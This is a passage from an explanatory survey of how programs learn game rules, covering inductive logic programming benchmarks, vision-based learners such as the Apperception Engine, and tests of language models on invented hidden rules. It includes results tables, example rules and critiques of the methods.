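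Björnsson tested the method on three games. In Breakthrough, each side has sixteen pawns and wins by getting one to the far side of the board. The other two games have the same goal, but one uses checkers pieces and the other uses chess pieces. In the chess version, a knight can also win by reaching the last row. The records came from players who moved at random, and each experiment ran 20 times.

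When the records listed every legal move in each position, 50 games were enough to learn the correct automaton for every piece in every run. Learning the pawn's automaton took less than a hundredth of a second, and learning the queen's took about 40 seconds.

When the records showed only the move that was played, they contained no negative examples. Björnsson therefore assumed that a move is legal if it appears somewhere in the records, or if every version of it with one step left out does, and that any other move is illegal. With 1,000 games, the learner recovered all the chess pieces, though the queen now took about seven minutes. It could not learn the checkers piece, which can make several jumps in one turn. Even 1,000 games contained too few of these multiple jumps, so under the assumption the correct automaton appeared to allow illegal moves. Among the chess pieces, the average number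 of games needed before the records fitted the correct automaton ranged from about two for a pawn to about 150 for a queen.

To gain this efficiency, Björnsson left out most of chess's awkward rules: castling, en passant, promotion, the pawn's two-square advance and the ban on leaving the king in check. In the checkers game, jumped pieces stay on the board. The definition of the class already fixes what a move does, so the learner only has to find the legal moves, the starting position and a simple test for the end of the game. Within these limits, the result is exact and fast. The automata generated the legal moves in a Breakthrough position in 7 microseconds, against 159 for a leading general game player that used GDL.

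### Fifty games from the competition

In their 2019 study, Cropper and colleagues wanted to test learners on games that were not chosen to suit them. They took 50 games from the general game playing competition, including Checkers, Sudoku, Sokoban, the Prisoner's Dilemma and versions of old video games. The games have one to four players. Minimal Decay has the shortest description, with two rules, and Asylum has the longest, with 101.

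For each game, a program played 1,000 matches of up to 100 steps, choosing its moves at random. The learners had four separate tasks per game, 200 in all: `legal` (legal moves), `next` (the effects of moves), `goal` (payoffs) and `terminal` (the end of the game). The researchers set aside part of the records for testing and gave each learner 30 minutes per relation.

Earlier studies often gave the learner useful concepts in advance. One chess system started with the concept of check, and one Sudoku system started with "same row" and "same column". Cropper and colleagues supplied only the basic terms in the competition's game descriptions, such as the contents of a cell and the order of the numbers, and the types of object each term applies to. A learner that needed the concept of a row therefore had to construct it from these terms.

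They compared four systems:

- Aleph takes one example, constructs the most specific rule that covers it, and then looks for a simpler and more general version.
- ASPAL writes out every possible rule and has a solver choose among them.
- Metagol fills in templates, such as "P holds between A and B if Q holds between A and C, and R between C and B". It can also invent new concepts.
- ILASP, short for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs, looks for the shortest set of rules that fits. The researchers used a special version, ILASP*, which considers only rules relevant to a growing selection of the examples.

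The simplest methods in their comparison learn no rules. They either accept every fact as true or assume that nothing changes. Another method finds the five most similar states in the records and takes a majority vote.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Tasks solved perfectly | `next` tasks solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 48% | 4% | 0% |
| Nothing changes | 56% | 4% | 0% |
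| Five most similar states | 80% | 19% | 0% |
| Aleph | 66% | 18% | 4% |
| ASPAL | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Metagol | 69% | 34% | 6% |
| ILASP* | 86% | 40% | 18% |

The researchers warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because each system's settings could change its score. ASPAL, for example, ran out of time on most tasks because it had to write out so many rules.

ILASP* solved 26 of the 50 `terminal` tasks, 23 of the `goal` tasks and 22 of the `legal` tasks, but only nine of the `next` tasks. Because a complete rule book needs all four parts, ILASP* cannot have learned more than nine of the 50 games completely.

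Rock-paper-scissors was one of the games whose `next` task only ILASP* solved. ILASP*'s solution has five rules: one for the counter, one for the winner, one for the loser, and two for draws. The two draw rules are identical except that one names player 1 and the other player 2. ILASP* needed both because it had no way to express that two players are different. A single draw rule for any players P and Q would apply in every round, because P and Q could be the same player, whose move always matches itself.

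The solution is correct, but its original form uses variables such as V0 and V8 and repeats the type of every object, so the researchers also printed a tidier version. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can understand rules like these well enough to use them.

### Why 86 per cent accuracy left most tasks unsolved

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of true facts that the rules imply, and the share of false facts that they don't imply. With $p$ positive and $n$ negative test examples, of which the rules get $tp$ and $tn$ right,

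$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{tp}{p} + \frac{tn}{n}\right).$$

The researchers chose this measure because negative examples far outnumber positive ones. A learner that rejected every fact would score well on ordinary accuracy but only 50 per cent on this one.

Balanced accuracy still gives a lot of credit for copying the old state, much as the overlap scores on Platform Jumpers do. On Breakthrough's `next` task, predicting that nothing changes scores 96 per cent and ILASP* scores 97 per cent, but neither has the right rules. On Checkers, ILASP* scores 95 per cent, also without solving the task.

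The gap also widened because the two systems handled running out of time differently. ILASP* returned the best rules it had found so far, which earned a partial score. Metagol returned rules only if it had a complete solution, so failing to cover the last 1 per cent of the examples could leave it with no rules at all. When the researchers let Metagol learn from a random sample of the examples, its balanced accuracy rose from 69 to 76 per cent.

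The stricter figure matters more for playing a game, because a planner that looks ahead feeds each predicted state back into the rules, and mistakes accumulate. If the rules get 99 per cent of next states completely right and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 50 moves in a row without a mistake is about 60 per cent.

Some of the perfect solutions were easy. In 4 per cent of the tasks, neither the training nor the test examples contained a positive case, so a learner could get full marks with no rules.

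### The concept of a line in Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. A person would define a line once and then refer to it. The competition's description also does this, defining lines through rows, columns and diagonals, and its payoff rules take 14 clauses with 72 literals. Without those intermediate concepts, the payoff rules would need more than 400 literals.

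The difficulty is already visible in one kind of line:

```
row(P) :- cell(A,Y,P), cell(B,Y,P), cell(C,Y,P), cell(D,Y,P),
          succ(A,B), succ(B,C), succ(C,D).
```

This rule needs seven conditions, four for the discs and three to make the columns adjacent. A diagonal needs three more because the height also changes. The researchers limited ILASP* to five conditions per rule and did not let it invent concepts, because the search would otherwise have been too large. With these limits, ILASP* could at best have listed lines by their exact positions, which takes many rules.

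Metagol can invent concepts, but it has trouble with programs of more than about eight clauses. Invention is hard because the records show only boards, payoffs and whether the game has ended, with no examples labelled "line". The learner has to choose whether to add a concept, how many arguments to give it and how to define it, and it can test these choices only after it also finds the rules that use the concept. A partly correct definition of a line may not improve any prediction, so the search gets little guidance.

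Cropper and colleagues report that the systems usually ran out of time rather than finding a wrong answer. So the main obstacle in 2019 was the size of the search, although the researchers could not be sure that 1,000 random matches provided enough evidence for every game.

### Skilled players and random players

In at least one game, Untwisty Corridor, the training records for the `terminal` task never showed the game ending. ILASP* therefore returned no rules, which fitted the training records perfectly but not the test records, which did include an ending. Random players often reach the move limit before the game ends naturally, and they may never use some of the rules.

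*Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (Flynn, 2020) tested whether better players provide better records for learning rules. Flynn generated skilled games with Sancho, the program that won the 2014 general game playing competition, and also generated random games. Metagol, Aleph and ILASP learned from skilled games, random games or a mixture, and Flynn tested the learned rules on both kinds of play. He also varied the number of games.

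Some games were easier to learn under certain of these conditions, but Flynn found no statistically significant overall trend. More records did not reliably make the learned rules more accurate either. This fits the earlier finding that the systems mostly ran out of time, since a learner that can't finish its search gains little from better evidence. It also fits the theory that skilled and random players each leave some rules unused. Flynn could compare the learned rules with the true ones only on sampled positions, because a game like checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ states.

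### Shrinking the search

More recent work has made the search much faster. Before Popper sees any examples, a program called SHRINKER uses the background facts to find rules that could never be useful. For instance, no number comes both before and after another, so a rule that contains both `succ(A,B)` and `succ(B,A)` can never apply. A number also has only one successor, so a rule that contains both `succ(A,B)` and `succ(A,C)` has a redundant condition. Cropper and colleagues prove that removing such rules never removes the best solution.

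Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, address another source of wasted work: a solver may generate rules that differ only in the names of their variables and so mean the same thing. Finding every such pair is computationally hard, so their method uses a quick check that catches many duplicates and always keeps at least one version of each rule.

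| Rule to be learned | Popper alone | With the addition | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duikoshi: whose turn is next | 6.5 hours | 1 second | SHRINKER |
| Horseshoe: end of the game | 10 hours | 33 seconds | SHRINKER |
| Rock-paper-scissors: next score | 353 seconds | 51 seconds | SHRINKER |
| Sokoban: end of the game | 1,075 seconds | 59 seconds | Symmetry breaking |

The Sokoban figures include only the time spent generating candidates, while the others include the whole learning time. These figures are some of the largest gains. Across 419 tasks, many of them not games, SHRINKER made learning significantly faster on 178 and slower on 18, where the average delay was about a second.

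On the dataset's version of Connect Four, a team game for four players, Popper alone did not finish learning the payoff rules within an hour, but with SHRINKER it finished in 133 seconds. SHRINKER also cut the time for learning the rule for whose turn is next from 24 minutes to 19 seconds. The other three tasks, which cover legal drops, the contents of the board and the end of the game, still reached the one-hour limit even with SHRINKER.

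When Popper reaches the limit, it returns the best rules it has found, but it has not proved that no better set exists. If it finishes, it has proved this only for the training examples and within the permitted search space, so a learned rule can still do poorly on new examples. For payoffs in Tiger vs Dogs, Popper without SHRINKER learned a rule with a balanced accuracy of just 58 per cent, while accepting every example would score 50 per cent.

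### Language models that propose rules

Another way to shorten the search is to have a language model suggest the candidates. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's overall loop but replaces the constraint solver with a language model. The model receives the background facts, all the examples and a list of permitted relations, and proposes three candidates at a time, which Prolog tests. If none is a full solution, the model receives feedback on whether the best candidate was too general, too specific or badly written, along with some of the examples that candidate got wrong. The system keeps any rule that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, then prompts the model for further rules to cover the remaining positive examples.

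Benterki and colleagues tried three language models on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark collection, nine of which were game tasks from the competition dataset. Each task came in two versions, one with the original names and one with every relation's name replaced by a code, so that `succ` might become `p3`. A model that merely recognised familiar words would do worse on the second version, even though the logic is the same.

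All three models solved all 30 tasks in both versions. Without the names, however, they needed more attempts:

| System | Average rounds, original names | Average rounds, coded names | Average time, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 seconds |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 seconds |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 seconds |
| Popper | 6.8 | names make no difference | 82 seconds |

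These averages cover all 30 tasks. Among the game tasks, learning the effects of moves in Buttons and Lights took up to seven rounds with the original names and up to 14 with codes. To learn the scoring in Attrition, Gemini needed one round with the original names and wrote three rules with eight literals. With coded names it needed four rounds, and its rules had 18 literals. The model could find solutions without the original names, but the names helped it find them sooner and write them more briefly.

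This is good evidence that the models used the structure of the examples, although the test leaves some clues in place. It renames only relations, so a list such as `p3(0,1)`, `p3(1,2)`, `p3(2,3)` would still look like counting. The benchmark tasks are also public, and the training data may have included them or similar problems. Benterki and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect success rate partly reflects their choice of benchmark, on which Popper also solves every task in less time.

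Language models can, however, work with less guidance. Popper's tasks specify how many variables, conditions and rules a solution may have, but ALBI worked without these limits. In a task from Zendo, a game where players guess a secret rule about arrangements of pieces, ALBI used "not equal", which wasn't on the list of permitted relations. It found a solution in four rounds, while Popper took 26. Using "not equal" would also have let ILASP* write one draw rule for rock-paper-scissors instead of two.

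"Solved" here means only that the rules fit all the examples supplied. In a program-analysis task with no negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro had a correct rule, but when it was asked to simplify its answer, it replaced that rule with an incorrect one that passed every test.

### Where the symbols come from

All these learners start with records that people or programs have already translated into useful symbols. In rock-paper-scissors, the background facts include which move beats which, and that is a large part of the game. In Fizz Buzz, where players replace multiples of three and five with words, the facts include which numbers divide which, so the learner has to find the rule for a correct answer but doesn't have to discover division.

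The choice of symbols also removes many wrong answers before the search begins. A Connect Four record written in terms of cells, discs and players leaves out the colour of the board and the sound of a falling disc, so the learner can't mistake them for part of the rules. The records also contain no misread positions, and they list every legal move, while someone watching a real game would see only the moves played.

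From such records, these programs can find exact rules that people can read, at least for small games and for parts of larger ones. The results don't show that a program could choose the symbols itself. A learner that starts from a picture of the board has to find the squares and pieces before it can record any facts. Kaiser's system did this with videos of board games.

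## Systems that start from video or screen images

A camera records patches of colour, not pieces and squares. Before a program can learn that a pawn moves forward, it has to identify which patches are pawns, match each pawn from one frame to the next, and exclude the player's hand from the game.

Mistakes in reading the images carry over into the rules. In the first round of rock-paper-scissors described earlier, paper beat stone. If a vision system misread the paper as scissors, the record would show scissors beating stone. Inductive logic programming, in its basic form, searches for rules that fit every example, so one misreading can produce a false rule or leave it with no rules.

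### Dice and cards

Some of the first attempts came from the University of Leeds. *Autonomous learning for a cognitive agent using continuous models*, by Magee, Needham and colleagues, proposed a program that would watch and listen to a scene with unfamiliar objects and learn enough to join in. Santos, Magee and Cohn used a game in which a player takes two objects off the table when their faces match. They wanted a program to work out basic properties of equality from it without starting from any notion of number.

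Santos, Colton and Magee (2006), in *Predictive and descriptive approaches to learning game rules from vision data*, compared two ways of learning a dice game from the output of a vision system. With Progol, an inductive logic programming system, the researchers had to specify in advance which concepts to learn. The other system, HR, built a general theory of the data without being given a particular problem, so the researchers then had to pick out the game's rules from its other findings.

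Perception errors badly affected the Leeds group's results. In *Learning Physically-Instantiated Game Play Through Visual Observation*, Barbu, Narayanaswamy and Siskind (2010) review the group's experiments and report that its vision system was 83 to 100 per cent accurate on a dice game. Only one of nine experiments on three dice and card games produced a complete and correct set of rules.

### A robot that plays tic-tac-toe

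Barbu and colleagues avoided most perception errors by controlling the whole setting. Their robot played both sides of a game with an ordinary tic-tac-toe set, and a camera photographed the board after each move. Two programs had the true rules and chose legal moves at random. A third program had to learn the rules from the photographs and from labels that gave the winner, if any, after each turn.

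The robot played tic-tac-toe, hexapawn and four variants of hexapawn. In hexapawn, each side has three chess pawns on a three-by-three board. A player wins by getting a pawn to the far side and loses if unable to move.

The vision software only had to find a three-by-three grid and decide whether each square held an X, an O or nothing. It made two errors in about 2,000 readings, both while the robot was clearing the board after training, so neither affected the learned rules. A tic-tac-toe training run takes about 200 readings, so if each reading had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, only 13 per cent of runs would be error-free.

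Progol learned correct rules for all six games from about six matches of tic-tac-toe or ten of each kind of hexapawn. In simulations, six matches were too few for hexapawn because they often included no case of a player losing with no legal move left. The researchers avoided skilled play because it leaves out too many situations.

The learned rule for winning at tic-tac-toe is short. With clearer names for the variables, it reads:

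```
outcome(Player,Board,Result) :-
    owns_piece(Result,Piece),
    at(Row1,Col1,Board,Piece),
    at(Row2,Col2,Board,Piece),
    at(Row3,Col3,Board,Piece),
    linear(Row1,Col1,Row2,Col2,Row3,Col3).
```

Under this rule, a side wins if three of its pieces lie in a line. The rule is short because the researchers had already defined `linear`, the kind of concept that the learners in the Connect Four experiments lacked. The researchers also supplied arithmetic, the meanings of "forward", "sideways" and "opponent", and the principle that a move leaves the rest of the board unchanged.

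### Kaiser's search for the simplest formula

In *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity*, Kaiser (2012) objected to the number of hand-written definitions in this approach. Kaiser's program starts with four relations between neighbouring squares, for rows, columns and each diagonal direction. It finds the board by looking for straight lines and tells pieces apart by colour. Because a hand over the board can produce false positions, the program ignores frames where it detects a hand or more than two changes at once. It then takes a majority vote among the frames in between. This works for the five games tested, but it might discard a move such as castling, which changes four squares.

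For each game, the videos last about two minutes in total. Kaiser used these numbers of demonstrations:

| Game | First player wins | Second player wins | Unfinished or drawn | Illegal moves | Time to learn the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 120 seconds |
| Connect Four | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 98 seconds |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 16 seconds |
| Pawn Whopping (pawns only) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 906 seconds |
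| Tic-tac-toe | 4 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 8 seconds |

To learn how a player wins, the program compares winning boards with boards that nobody has won. It looks for a formula that is true of every winning board and of none of the others, starting with the simplest kinds:

1. It begins with formulas that use only one variable, and so can refer to only one square at a time.
2. It looks for chains, in which the same step repeats a fixed number of times. Four yellow discs in a row, for example, are three steps from one yellow disc to the next.
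3. It tries formulas about connected squares, first with only "there is" and then also with "for every". After those, it tries formulas about squares that need not be connected. It repeats this with more and more levels of "there is" and "for every" inside one another.
4. If nothing works, it allows one more variable and starts again.

At each stage, the program writes complete descriptions of small groups of squares and keeps those that fit a winning board but none of the others. It then deletes every unnecessary condition and chooses the shortest remaining description.

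One of Kaiser's examples uses two Breakthrough boards that are identical except for a white piece on the far row. The program returns

$$\exists x\,\bigl(W(x) \land \forall y\,\neg C(x,y)\bigr),$$

which means that there is a white piece $x$ with no square beyond it in its column. The program had no concept of a "last row", but this formula defines one.

Legal moves are harder to learn. The program can compare successive boards to find that a move in Connect Four turns an empty square red or yellow. That rule alone would allow a disc to float in mid-air, so Kaiser also recorded illegal moves. In one illustration, the program is given a legal move, in which a red disc is dropped onto a yellow one, and an illegal placement of a red disc. It infers that there must be a yellow disc directly below the new one. This is the simplest formula that separates the two boards, but it is wrong, because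 a disc can also rest on a red disc or on the bottom of the frame. The program needed the full set of videos to learn the correct rule.

A few videos were enough partly because someone who knew the games chose demonstrations that ruled out wrong formulas, much as the teacher in Angluin's method supplies counterexamples.

### The Apperception Engine

In all these systems, the program finishes interpreting the images before it starts learning rules, so it can't use the rules to correct a misreading. The Apperception Engine interprets images and learns rules at the same time. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) describes an early version that needed its input as symbols. *Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) extended it to images.

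The engine explains a record by constructing a theory, which consists of types of object, starting facts, rules and constraints. Some rules describe what else is true at the same moment, and others describe what will be true at the next one. The theory has to reproduce the record and also meet four "unity conditions", which Evans and colleagues based on Immanuel Kant's account of how the mind combines sensations into a single experience:

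- **Spatial unity:** in every state, a chain of relations connects every pair of objects.
- **Conceptual unity:** every property or relation appears in a constraint. For example, a light is either on or off, and each block is in exactly one cell.
- **Static unity:** every state obeys all the constraints and all the rules about a single moment.
- **Temporal unity:** whenever the conditions of a rule about change hold, its result holds at the next step.

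These conditions exclude many theories that would fit the record. *Making sense of sensory input* reports that performance fell noticeably when the researchers removed any one condition. The engine also can't write a rule about one particular object or moment, which makes it harder to memorise the record.

#### Learning to see and learning the rules as one problem

The engine interprets images with a binary neural network, in which every input, weight and output is 0 or 1. A unit with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ switches on if at least half of the inputs match their weights:

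$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i = w_i] \ge \left\lceil \frac{n}{2} \right\rceil.$$

Logical statements can express this condition exactly, so Evans and colleagues can combine the network, the possible rules, the record and the unity conditions into one satisfiability problem. The task in such a problem is to determine whether a set of unknowns can be given true or false values that make every statement in a list true. Some unknowns stand for the network's weights, and others for what each rule contains. A solver chooses values for all the unknowns at once and looks for the solution with the best score.

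The score has to prevent an easy way out. If the network treated every image as the same thing, nothing would ever seem to change and the theory would need no rules. Suppose the record is 00, 10, 01, 11, 01, 10. One solution puts 00 and 01 in a class $p$ and the other two patterns in a class $q$, with the rules that $p$ turns into $q$ and $q$ into $p$. Another puts all four patterns in $p$. The engine compares them in much the same way as minimum description length does, by adding the length of the theory to the number of bits needed to pick out each pattern from its class:

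| Solution | Length of theory | Bits for the six patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ alternate | 5 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 11 |
| Everything is $p$ | 1 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 13 |

The first solution wins, and each further pattern in the record increases its lead by one bit.

The rules can also help interpret an unclear image. In one test, the engine received fifteen handwritten digits, one image at a time, which formed the groups 101, 111, 121, 131 and 141. A pre-trained network rated the last digit as more likely to be a 6 than a 1. The engine read it as a 1 because the sequence then follows a simple pattern, in which each group starts and ends with 1 and the middle digit rises by one each time.

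#### Sokoban from 17 images

In Sokoban, the player moves a man around a grid and pushes blocks onto target squares. Evans and colleagues gave the engine sequences of noisy images, each 20 pixels by 20, along with the player's moves. From one sequence of 17 images, it learned twelve rules. Four describe how the man moves, four say when he is pushing a block in each direction, and four say where the block goes. In the notation used earlier, the two rules for a push to the south are:

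```
p3(Y)           :- in1(X,C1), in2(Y,C2), below(C1,C2), action(south).
next(in2(Y,C2)) :- p3(Y), in2(Y,C1), below(C1,C2).
```

`in1` gives the man's cell, `in2` gives a block's cell, and `below(C1,C2)` means that C2 is directly below C1. The engine invented `p3`, and a reader has to compare the two rules to see that it means "this block is being pushed south".

Evans and colleagues verified that the twelve rules correctly predict the effects of moves on Sokoban maps of any size, with any number of blocks. But the rules don't define which moves are available or how the player wins. For example, a Sokoban player can't push a block if another block is behind it, and none of the rules includes this restriction.

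This was the best result from ten sequences of 22 steps each. The engine learned from the first part of each sequence, and the researchers tested it on the rest. To pass, it had to accept every correct image and reject every incorrect one. Most sequences didn't contain enough information. Three sequences led to theories with perfect test scores, but the researchers could confirm only one as correct for every map.

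For comparison, Evans and colleagues trained two LSTMs, neural networks designed for sequences, first on a sequence with enough information to recover the right rules and then on larger sets of sequences. The networks improved with more data but levelled off before reaching perfect accuracy, and their results varied with their random starting weights.

The engine's precision requires a lot of computation. That single sequence took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer, and the satisfiability problem grows exponentially with the length of the theory. Evans and colleagues expected Pac-Man to be much harder because it has more pixels, colours and objects, and more complex rules. The engine also assumes that each state and move lead to exactly one next state, so it can't express rules that involve rolling dice.

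### Rebuilding games from screenshots

In *GameReplica*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave image-reading language models up to two hours to explore a web game and build a working copy. A model could click, drag, press keys and reset the game, but it saw the results only as screenshots and had no access to the game's code or the wider internet. It also had to write a list of the game's rules, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to win the game.

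The benchmark has 25 puzzles and board games, including Sokoban, Connect Four and Reversi, each at five levels of difficulty. The first level has only the rules needed for the basic game. The second is larger and adds a simple constraint, and the third uses the game's standard size. The fourth adds a new mechanism, such as a lock and key, and the fifth adds features such as scoring, step limits or ways to lose. Every rule has to affect play, and a player must be able to discover it in a finite number of actions.

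Each game comes with a reference list of rules about its appearance, legal actions, state changes, boundaries, endings and starting layout. One language model scores the results and another checks the scores. The scores measure how well the written list matches the reference rules, how many of those rules the copy's code implements, and how closely the copy resembles the original.

| Model | Rules stated | Rules in the code | Appearance | Average |
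|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 67% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 39% | 63% | 43% |
| Grok v4.5 | 16% | 23% | 45% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9% | 14% | 31% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 4% | 8% | 26% | 13% |
| Deepseek-Flash | 1% | 4% | 7% | 4% |

Every model did best on appearance and worst on stating the rules. The code scored higher than the written list of rules, even though only the list could earn half marks for a partly correct rule. The models therefore seem to have put some rules into their programs without writing them in the list.

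The code score also has a weakness, because the judges read the code and don't compare the two games move by move. Qiao and colleagues call 88 per cent of Claude's copies "faithful", but by a low standard. A copy qualifies if its two rule scores average at least 50 per cent and its appearance score is at least 60.

Qiao and colleagues say that copies which looked right but broke the rules went wrong in the gameplay, in deciding who had won or lost, or at the boundaries, but they don't report separate scores for each kind of rule. Boundary rules cover what happens when, for example, a player walks into a wall. An agent can easily miss these if it tries only moves that work, so Qiao and colleagues instructed the models to try illegal moves too. Scores for stating the rules fell as the games became harder. Claude's went from 55 per cent at the first level to 52 at the fifth, and Grok's from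 21 to 7.

Most of the weaker models' failures began before they wrote any code. Some wrote scripts to decode the screenshots pixel by pixel instead of viewing them as images, and lost track of the layout. A language model that reviewed the failures attributed 36 of the 60 it examined from Deepseek-Flash to this. Taking more screenshots didn't make up for poor interpretation. Grok averaged 74 per game, while Claude averaged 23.

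### How much the systems knew in advance

| System | Built-in knowledge about the images | Built-in knowledge about the rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbu and colleagues | A three-by-three grid with X, O or nothing in each place | Lines, directions, arithmetic, opponents, and that other squares stay the same | About 6 to 10 random games |
| Kaiser | How to find a board, pieces and hands | Neighbouring squares, and a way to express repeated steps | 5 to 25 chosen videos |
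| Apperception Engine (Sokoban) | The size of a cell and the number of types of object | The unity conditions, and a language that allows only general rules | One sequence of 17 images |
| GameReplica | Whatever the model learned in training | Whatever the model learned in training, possibly including the game itself | Up to 50 screenshots of the original |

Having less built-in knowledge can be a disadvantage. The Leeds programs had almost none of the concepts that Barbu and colleagues supplied. Their rules referred to particular labels from the vision system, such as `tex0`, so they were closer to a list of cases than to general rules.

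A program can learn some of this knowledge. *Characterizing Predicate Arity and Spatial Structure for Inductive Learning of Game Rules* describes a system that tracks pieces in games such as the Towers of Hanoi and works out the layout of the board from the places they occupy. In a simpler test than Sokoban, Evans and colleagues gave the Apperception Engine strings of 0s and 1s without saying where one symbol ended and the next began. The engine tried several symbol lengths, and the solution with the best score was correct for all six strings.

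The language models' prior knowledge is the hardest to establish. Their training data probably included descriptions of Sokoban and Connect Four, and perhaps code for both. They were instructed not to assume the rules of a game they recognised, but we can't tell from the scores whether they followed that instruction. A good copy of Connect Four is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the rules from the screenshots. Games with newly invented rules are a better test.

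## Controlled tests of language models on games with hidden rules

In these tests, an experimenter invents a rule, adds it to a game, shows a language model some play, and asks it to state the rule. The experimenter then compares the answer with the actual rule. Because the rule is invented, the experimenter knows the correct answer and can be fairly sure that the model has never read about it. In some tests the model only reads a record of play, while in others it also makes moves and learns which ones are allowed.

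### Planted rules in chess, poker, dice and blackjack

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin et al., 2025) added hidden rules to four familiar games. For example, a roll with a prime total might beat every other roll in the dice game, and a blackjack hand with a prime total might win even if it went over 21.

The chess version has eight types of piece, each with one rule. Four of the rules come from a set of six ordinary ones, such as moving any number of squares diagonally, and the other four come from a set of six planted ones. There are 15 ways to choose four rules from each set, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, with one transcript for each. A transcript typically covers 10 to 12 rounds, with each side moving once per round, so each rule appears about three times.

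That is sometimes too little to determine the rule. In one sample entry, a red king goes from m14 to o13, two columns across and one row down. This fits both the ordinary rule for a knight's move and a planted rule, "any number of squares in a straight line, then one square diagonally", because the king could have gone one square across and then one diagonally. The transcript gives only the start and end of each move. The prompt also required models to state a single rule without expressing any uncertainty, so they could not report the ambiguity.

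Jin and colleagues compared four non-reasoning language models with four reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Most models scored above 90 per cent on the ordinary rules. On one planted chess rule, "any number of squares in a straight line, then exactly two squares vertically", non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 per cent, while the reasoning models scored below 25 per cent. The gap was similar in the other three games.

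### The proposed explanation

Jin and colleagues explain the gap with a model of how errors build up. They treat the correct answer as a point in space and the language model's current belief as another point. At step $k$ the language model asks itself a sub-question, answers it, and moves its belief. If $e_k$ is the remaining error, then

$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k.$$

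Here $\alpha_k$ measures how relevant the sub-question is, $\varepsilon_k$ is random error in the answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight the language model gives to the answer. A relevant question shrinks the old error, a misleading one (with negative $\alpha_k$) enlarges it, and every answer adds some noise. From this they derive a theorem that the expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is always a best length.

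The theorem fails in its simplest case. If every step has the same weight $\gamma$ and relevance $\alpha$, their own formula for the expected squared error after $N$ steps simplifies to

$$C + (b_0 - C)\,\rho^{2N}, \qquad \rho = 1-\gamma\alpha, \qquad C = \frac{\sigma^2\gamma^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $b_0$ is the squared error at the start and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This expression moves steadily towards $C$ and never turns round. With $b_0=4$, $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the error goes from 4 to 2.5 to 1.66 and on down towards 0.57. More reasoning does harm in this case only if the first guess was already better than $C$, and then it does harm from the first step. The equation is still a reasonable picture of how one bad step can spoil later ones, but it doesn't show that long reasoning must eventually hurt.

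The hand-labelled mistakes are better evidence. Two annotators sorted the failures of three reasoning models, and in most games over 80 per cent were errors in answering a sub-question. The largest group was misapplied arithmetic, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers, which accounted for 47 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's failures in chess. Other failures came from generalising too early or inventing a rule the transcript didn't support. The non-reasoning models don't produce comparable working, so the labels can't show whether they avoid these mistakes or make them without writing them down.

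Jin and colleagues then gave the reasoning models a template for listing the pieces or cards, proposing rules and checking them. They also gave them worked examples that avoid arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy on several planted rules in chess and dice rose by 20 to 40 per cent, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the non-reasoning models. This suggests that the earlier problem was badly directed reasoning rather than reasoning itself, though the reasoning models also had the help of worked examples, which the non-reasoning models didn't get.

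The choice of models is a more serious weakness. All four non-reasoning models were large flagship systems, but only one of the four reasoning models, o3, was comparable. Two of the others had 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and the third was Grok-3-Mini. Most of the comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of model size.

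### Whether the result holds for newer models

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 newer models in a way that helps to separate the two. Its game adapts a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a secret rule and let them propose other triples. The rule was "any increasing sequence". Many people guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12, which could not reveal the mistake because they fit both rules.

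In the new version, the rule is a category of things. A model might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, guess "vertebrates", and have up to 20 turns to discover that the rule is "animals". Proposing three more vertebrates would not reveal the mistake, because they fit both rules. If the model proposes three beetles instead, the game accepts them, which shows that the guess is too narrow.

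| Model | Type | Rules found in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | reasoning | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | reasoning | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | non-reasoning (the best of its type) | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | small, reasoning | 21% |
| GPT-5-Nano | small, reasoning | 12% |

The larger reasoning models generally did better than the non-reasoning ones, and the two smallest reasoning models did worse than all of them. Size therefore probably caused much of the 2025 gap.

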